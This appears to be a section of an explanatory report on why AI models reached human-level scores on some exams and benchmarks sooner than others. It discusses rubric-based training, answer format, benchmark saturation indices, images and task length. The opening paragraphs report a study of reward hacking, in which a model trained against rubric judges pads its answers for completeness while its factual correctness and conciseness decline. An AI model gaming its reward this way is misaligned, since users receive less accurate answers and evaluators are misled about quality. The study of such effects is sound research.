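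Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence of this problem using Li and colleagues' rubrics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and had three leading AI models compare its answers with the original model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

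On a seven-point scale, the completeness of the trained model's answers rose by 1.07 points, while their factual correctness fell by 0.85 and their conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could be wrong.

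These results came from training with an accurate judge, and a weaker one made matters worse. By the end of medical training with the weaker judge, the three stronger judges unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria it had newly credited, up from 39% at the start.

There is some evidence from human readers in fiction. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) used a 4-billion-parameter model as both writer and judge, on the theory that recognising the better of two stories is easier than writing it. Training on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, made the stories better for about 100 steps and then worse, even though they kept improving on that criterion. The researchers therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave the newest one half the weight.

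With this method, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while training on a fixed rubric stalled within a few hundred. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. But an AI judge preferred stories from a larger model, with 14 billion parameters and none of this training, 72% of the time, so the training didn't make up for the difference in size. None of the stories were compared with a human writer's.

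A different approach is to learn the criteria from experts' writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a system that searches for criteria that distinguish expert text from a model's text, trains the model on them, and repeats until it finds no more. The method greatly improved sections of academic papers, Wikipedia sections and continuations of prize-winning fiction. Its developers acknowledge that the learned criteria don't yet fully capture what makes the experts' writing good.

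Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that researchers have also applied rubrics to legal judgment, medical consultation, research planning and emotional support. The paper cites a proof that any fixed, finite list of criteria will completely miss some possible standard of quality, though the proof doesn't rule out a list that is good enough for a particular exam.

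It isn't clear whether rubrics have brought any profession to human level sooner. The experiments mostly compare small models with their own earlier versions, and developers rarely disclose how they train their best models. The law school results don't show it either, because o3 earned its A+ grades in spring 2025, before Gunjal and colleagues published their method. OpenAI could already have been using something similar privately, though.

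### The same subject in two formats

Task format explains the 2023 order better than whether answers can be checked. GPT-4 did well on many multiple-choice exams but badly on both contest programs and English essays, even though a computer can check only the programs. For a closer test, the table compares two formats within the same subject. The bar exam figures are estimated percentiles among first-time takers, and the others are shares of the available marks.

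| Subject | Model | Options or short answers | Written answers or proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, bar exam | GPT-4 | 79th | 42nd |
| Finance, CFA Level III | GPT-4o (2024 study) | 63.4% | 46.2% |
| Finance, CFA Level III | GPT-5 | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Finance, CFA Level III | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 80.3% | 92.0% |
| Mathematics, AIME and USA olympiad | o1 | 74% | Below 5% |

(For the proofs, researchers tested a version of o1 that used extra computation.)

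The older models all did worse when they had to write out an argument. But only the law figures compare a model with people in both formats, and those figures depend on disputed essay marks. The gap in mathematics also reflects how much harder the olympiad problems are.

Newer models quickly closed such a gap in finance, though an AI model marked their written answers. In mathematics, the first gold-medal proofs came ten months after o1's AIME result. The delay between GPT-4's bar exam and o1's contest results was much longer, so format alone can't explain the order.

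The format of programming contests stayed the same from 2023 to 2025, but models' results went from very poor to elite once developers trained them on checkable answers. Question format therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the order. Checkable answers don't fully explain it either, because models also improved on law school essays.

### Sixty benchmarks

A much broader study found no advantage for open-ended questions, but it measured something other than human level. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, asked which benchmarks become saturated, meaning that they can no longer reliably tell the best models apart. They calculated an index from the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of questions n:

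SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

index = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

SE is an estimate of how much the gap between the two scores could vary by chance. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to SE and close to 0 when it is large. For a benchmark with 400 questions, a best score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 86%, SE is about 0.10 and the index is 0.86, which the researchers class as high.

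The usual formula for SE divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n instead, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. With the usual formula, the index in this example would be only 0.05. Switching formulas hardly changes the ranking of the 60 benchmarks, but only 18% of them stay in the same band of the study's five.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with closed formats, such as multiple choice, and 31 with open-ended ones. A regression that controlled for age, size and other properties also showed no reliable effect of format. The most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of questions.

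Older benchmarks tend to be more saturated, which complicates the comparison. If the open-ended benchmarks are older, they may resist saturation better than they appear to, and if they are younger, they may resist it less. Akhtar and colleagues list format among the comparisons that age distorts, but they also describe the two groups as balanced in age (p = 0.40). Even if the ages were perfectly balanced, a substantial effect could go undetected because the groups are so small. The shares of saturated benchmarks would have to differ by about 25 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance.

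Saturation also isn't the same as human level, as the researchers emphasise. Models can all be better than people and still differ measurably from one another, or they can all be equally bad. If the five best models scored between 10% and 12% on a benchmark with 400 questions, its index would be 0.96, even if people found the questions easy. The researchers call this stagnation, but a reader can't tell it from success by the index alone.

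The open-ended group presumably mixes programs and short mathematical answers, which a computer can check, with writing that needs a judge. The study is good evidence against assuming that a benchmark will last longer just because it isn't multiple choice. But it doesn't contradict the gaps in law and finance, because those gaps are about how soon a model matches people in each format.

### Images, length and attention

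Question format and checkable answers are only two of the features that made older benchmarks easy to overtake. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes benchmarks built to four criteria: the questions are text only, experts can answer them within hours, the answers are easy to grade, and experts do better than models. Models have caught up on so many of these tests that the article recommends dropping at least one criterion from new ones.

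Applied to some of the exams and work tests, the first three ingredients give a mixed picture:

| Test | Text only | Short | Easy to grade | Median or professional standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reached in November 2022 |
| Codeforces | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reached in September 2024 |
| AP English exams | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not reached by GPT-4 |
| Remote Labor Index | No | No | No | Not reached by July 2026 |

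The three features fit the earliest and latest tests in the order, but GRE Verbal and Codeforces share all three, and models reached human-level scores on them almost two years apart. The features are therefore better for identifying which tests models will reach human level on than for predicting when.

Images have the clearest separate effect. In an informal test, Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual each part first appears in. The best models scored around 40%, although the answers are easy to check and people can apparently do the task in well under half an hour. But models can also do well on exams with images. o1 scored 78.2% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with pictures, and OpenAI described that score as competitive with human experts.

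The effect of length is harder to isolate, because long assignments usually also involve images, unfamiliar software or missing context. Models can also get better at handling length. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80% on one test of keeping track of information in very long texts, while earlier models had scored below 40%.

How much effort developers put into a subject is the explanation hardest to separate from verifiability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of progress, concentrated in programming and mathematics, sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Answers in both subjects are easy to check, but AI companies had also deliberately targeted these subjects. Progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

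The two causes also reinforce each other. Developers have a reason to work on subjects where training is cheap, and programming also attracts them because it is valuable to customers and useful for building AI. Reading an analog clock is just as easy to check but has little commercial value, and models lagged far behind people at it. The clocks are images, so this example doesn't prove that neglect caused the lag, but it does show that easily checked answers aren't enough to bring models to human level.
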